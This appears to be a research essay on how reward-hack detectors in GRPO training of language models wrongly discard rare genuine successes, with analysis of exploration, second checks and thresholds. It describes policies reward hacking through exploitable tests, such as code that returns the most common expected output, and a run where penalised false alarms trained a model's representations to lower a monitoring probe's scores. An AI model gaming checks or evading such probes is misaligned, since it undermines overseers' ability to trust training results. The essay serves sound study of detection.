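Anomaly detectors tend to raise false alarms on rare successes. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an accurate predictor predicts the problem's solve rate p, so each success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p. A rule that flags gaps above 0.9 therefore flags every success on problems with a solve rate below 10%, and none on easier problems. Detectors that compare behaviour with a trusted policy can have the same bias, because a first solution often relies on a method the trusted policy rarely uses.

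Suspicion of surprising successes is often justified. Suppose the policy uses an exploit that always works in 1% of its rollouts. Hacks then make up about 2% of the rewarded rollouts on problems that it solves in half of its honest attempts, but about 91% on problems that it solves in one honest attempt out of 1,000. A success on a very hard problem is therefore probably a hack, but the remaining 9% are honest solutions, which a developer would most like to keep.

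### What a group loses with its only success

In a GRPO group of 16 with k successes, each success gets an advantage of

√((16 − k) / k)

In a group of 16 answers, a lone success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. If the detector drops that success, the other 15 answers have equal rewards and the group provides no learning signal. In a group with eight successes, dropping one only raises the advantage of the other seven from 1.00 to 1.07.

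For this reason, even a detector that makes purely random errors does the most harm on hard problems. If it flags a share f of legitimate successes, a group with k successes loses all of them with probability f^k. For f = 40%, roughly the probe's rate at its loose threshold, the probability is 40% for a group with one success, 16% with two, 2.6% with four and under 0.1% with eight.

Penalising a wrongly flagged answer does more damage than dropping it. Setting the lone success's reward to 0 has the same effect as dropping the answer, but setting it to −1 gives the answer an advantage of −3.87, so the update discourages the policy's first solution. Soft gating does no harm here because group normalisation restores the full advantage, as it would for a first hack.

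Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening can sharply increase the number of groups without a learning signal, which shrinks the effective batch. Verma advises developers to log the share of such groups from the first step, because learning can stop while other measurements look normal. Developers could record it before and after screening to tell problems that are too hard from those where the detector removed the successes.

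Under a penalty, false alarms can also train an honest policy to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues describe a run with a low-threshold probe in which no hacking appeared, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at first and almost none by step 400. Over that time, the model's internal representations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, by about half as much as in typical runs that hacked. The shift reduced false alarms in this run, but it might also make the probe less likely to detect a later hack.

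### Waiting for another success

Suppose a policy solves a class of problems once in 1,000 attempts, and each training step contains 256 attempts. The chance of at least one success in a step is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%, so the first success takes 4.4 steps on average. If the detector discards 80% of these successes, the chance of a usable success falls to 0.0002 per attempt, and the first one takes about 20 steps.

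The wait can be much longer in an unlucky run. A 95% chance of at least one retained success takes 12 steps without the detector and 59 with it. Later progress is also slower, because each retained success makes the next one more likely, and the detector discards most successes of this kind until they become familiar.

The delay for an individual problem can last longer than the training run. Wong and colleagues' coding runs made about 6.5 passes through 992 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem per pass, or roughly 100 attempts per problem. A problem with a solve rate of 0.001 has about a 10% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. If the detector discards 80% of successes, the chance of a usable success falls to about 2%.

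### How much learning depends on rare successes

Many training problems are too hard for the model when training starts. *GHPO* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 52% of the roughly 900,000 competition problems in NuminaMath-1.5.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied what happens when a model never succeeds in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given end node. They tried four training methods, including three that give credit for useful steps or encourage varied answers, but the model's success rate stayed at zero with all of them. On a smaller network with three branches of three nodes each, the model's success rate started at about 20%, and all four methods worked.

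Two of the methods reward intermediate steps, scoring each step by how often solutions that continue from it succeed. If no solution succeeds, the steps get no credit either. A detector that discarded every success would also leave standard GRPO with no successes to learn from. Discarding 80% of them would slow its learning.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) give evidence in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that training makes poor use of unusual successes. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate when the model had between 1 and 16 attempts at a theorem, but with several hundred attempts the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original. When they ranked the correct proofs in each group by their initial probability, they found that GRPO seldom made the least likely ones more common.

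They corrected this with an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for common correct proofs:

r = R · (1 − 0.25 · (32 − rank) / 32)

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and rank runs from 0 for the most likely of the 32 answers to 31 for the least likely. A correct answer receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely. Another remedy was to take two optimisation steps on each batch. The first step can push the common proofs up to GRPO's clipping limit, and the second step then acts on the rare ones.

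This table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version solved at least once during a single pass through the training set:

| Training | Theorems solved | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,707 | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 | 153 |
| Two steps per batch | 8,008 | 301 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 | 316 |
| Both | 8,065 | 358 |

The last three versions also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but that penalty alone brought no substantial improvement in a separate test. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered the success rate when the model had only one or two attempts.

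If a solution has a probability of 1/512 and training makes it 20% more likely, the chance of finding it in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%, but the chance of finding it in one attempt rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%. A developer who measures only single-attempt accuracy might therefore not notice that a detector is discarding rare solutions.

He et al. didn't test what happens when a detector removes such solutions, so their evidence is indirect. Other work suggests that training depends less on them. *Learning on the Job* (2025) argues that GRPO's learning signal is greatest on problems that the model solves half the time. In a group of 16 attempts, the average absolute advantage is 1.00 with eight successes and 0.48 with one.

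A single success also gives a noisy update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the variance of the gradient averaged over a group's k successes is proportional to 1/k. The variance is therefore four times as large with one success as with four successes, so the update may reinforce accidental features of that one answer.

*CoRPO* (2025) cites findings that penalising wrong answers alone can work well, while rewarding only correct answers makes a model's output less varied. Training might therefore still work when some successes are lost, provided the algorithm can learn from failures. Standard GRPO can't learn from a group in which every remaining answer failed.

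Rare successes seem to matter mainly because they make further successes possible. If a detector removes the reward for the first few successes on a hard problem, the model may never learn to solve it. Losing a few does little harm on a problem the model already solves often.

### The conflict with exploration

Some learning methods deliberately give extra weight to the experiences that anomaly detectors distrust. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, stored an agent's past episodes and trained it to repeat the actions that had turned out better than expected. For each stored action, they minimised

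−log π(a | s) · max(R − V(s), 0)

where R is the return that followed the action and V(s) is the return that the agent's value network predicts. An action has no effect if its return was below the prediction, and the agent replays actions more often when they beat the prediction by more. A detector based on prediction error would flag many of the same actions.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door. An ordinary agent sometimes got the key by chance but didn't learn to do so consistently. An agent trained with self-imitation soon learned to collect the key and went on to find the door. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96% to 139% of human performance.

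The agent sometimes got stuck repeating an early success, and it learned nothing in the game Venture because it never received a positive reward there. A high score from a bug would also be better than expected, so the agent would replay the bug just as it would a real success.

An exploration bonus tries to produce the first success by paying the agent to visit unfamiliar states. Oh and colleagues tested a common version,

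β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the 25th earns a fifth of that. They used a gridworld where the agent could collect nearby apples, or find a key that opened a door to a more valuable treasure. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only the agent with both the bonus and self-imitation consistently learned to collect everything. A more recent paper, *Match or Replay* (2026), also concludes that self-imitation and exploration complement each other.

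An anomaly detector would work against both methods. The bonus sends the agent to unfamiliar places, where the detector is most likely to withhold rewards. If the detector withholds the treasure's reward on the first 25 visits, the bonus will have shrunk by 80% before the agent gets any credit for the treasure. Oh and colleagues didn't use a detector, so this conflict is inferred from the formulas.

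The unlikeliness reward has a related weakness when the checker can be exploited. He and colleagues could safely favour unusual answers because Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. In a coding task with an exploitable test, the first hack would also be unusual, so it would earn more than a common honest solution.

Keeping the task reward and the bonus separate would help a little. The detector can check only the task reward, so that it doesn't flag the bonus as an anomaly. The agent can keep its bonus even when the detector withholds the task reward.

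Opryshko and colleagues argue that MCVL, their method of testing each surprising transition on a copy of the agent, doesn't affect exploration because it controls only what enters the replay buffer. They cite its strong final performance as evidence. But MCVL also restarts the episode after each rejection. If it wrongly rejected the transition where the agent picks up the key in Montezuma's Revenge, the episode would restart there every time and the agent would never reach the door. The tasks they tested don't seem to require such long sequences of steps.

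### Checking again before deleting

The most direct remedy is to confirm each flag before discarding the reward. In the first example, the detector raised 67 flags, 18 of them correct. A second check with the same recall and false-positive rate, but independent errors, would also flag about 16 of the 18 hacks and two or three of the 49 legitimate successes. The share of flags that are wrong would fall from 73% to 13%, but recall would also fall, from 90% to 81%.

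The second check has to use different evidence from the first. If the first detector flags 80% of rare successes and an independent check confirms 5% of those flags, the policy loses 4% of its rare successes and the average wait rises from 4.4 steps to 4.6. If the second check is another anomaly detector that confirms 80% of the first detector's flags, the policy loses 64% of its rare successes and the average wait rises to about 11 steps.

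MCVL provides the best experimental support for a second check, since it did better in Box Moving than discarding every surprising reward. It also did about as well as testing every transition, so the first filter, which takes little compute, didn't miss much. However, training took up to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks, and the slowdown would be far greater for a language model.

### Replaying a success after its release

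A developer can also store a flagged success and train on it after a check clears it. With GRPO, the developer has to store the whole group.

Delaying a reward makes the sample old by the time the agent learns from it, and Oh and colleagues' results suggest that importance weighting, the usual correction, can waste the sample. A version of their replay method that used importance weights reached a median of 47% of human performance on Atari, compared with 139% for self-imitation, and was very unstable on many games. They suspect that the weights left little to learn from a good episode once the policy had moved away from it.

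Self-imitation avoids these weights, but its theoretical justification assumes a deterministic environment. In a game of chance, a lucky result would look like a good decision, and the agent would keep replaying it. Replay also makes errors in the check more harmful, because a hack that passes can influence many updates. Oh and colleagues tested replay without any withholding, so combining it with delayed release remains a proposal.

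### Setting the threshold by difficulty

A single threshold treats surprising successes on easy and hard problems alike. A developer could instead raise the threshold on hard problems, where high rewards are always surprising. Wong and colleagues compared several thresholds but applied each to the whole task, and MCVL also uses one threshold per task, so neither study tests this.

The earlier exploit shows why it may disappoint. In 10,000 attempts at problems with a solve rate of 0.001, the policy produces 100 hacks and about 10 real solutions. Here is what two thresholds might leave in the training data:

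| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hacks kept | Real solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Lenient | 50% | 20% | 50 | 8 |

The lenient threshold keeps six more real solutions but also lets through 40 more hacks. Under either threshold, hacks outnumber real solutions by at least five to one. A threshold can work on hard problems only if the detector is much better at telling hacks from real solutions.

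### Saving expensive checks for surprising rewards

In the same example, only about 110 of the 10,000 attempts earn a high reward. Checking all of them with a reliable but expensive method, such as hidden tests or a human expert, would remove the hacks and keep all ten real solutions. This would take about 110 checks, or 11 for each real solution.

Checking only the surprising rewards saves work as long as they stay rare. If an exploit spreads, the developer has to check more and more answers, or the predictor learns to expect the exploit's rewards and stops flagging them. The exploit also raises the pass rate on the problems it affects, so they may no longer look hard. A developer would therefore still need to check a random sample of ordinary-looking rewards.

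MCVL shows that surprise can be a useful signal for when to run an automatic check that takes a lot of compute. Developers could also use surprise to decide when to run hidden tests or consult an expert, but MCVL's experiments don't show how well that would work for language models.

### Making successes less rare

A developer can also make each success less critical by helping the policy succeed more often. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five nodes, into the training data. The model then learned to solve the large networks with ordinary rewards and the same algorithm. False alarms should do less harm in such a run because the policy no longer depends on a single lucky answer. Easier problems also reduced hacking in Wong and colleagues' coding task.

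Easier problems help only if they teach the skill that the harder ones require. When Prakash and Buvanesh added networks with two branches of five nodes to the training data, the model learned to explore only two branches, and when they added networks with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither mixture helped with the large networks.

Another option is partial credit, which *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests on programming problems that a model never solves completely. Rewarding only complete solutions failed, while rewarding the share of tests passed helped only briefly. The paper proposes starting with partial credit and then switching to rewarding only full passes. Partial credit lets the model learn from differences between answers before its first full success, but it is also a new proxy that the model can exploit, for example by writing code that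 returns the most common expected output.
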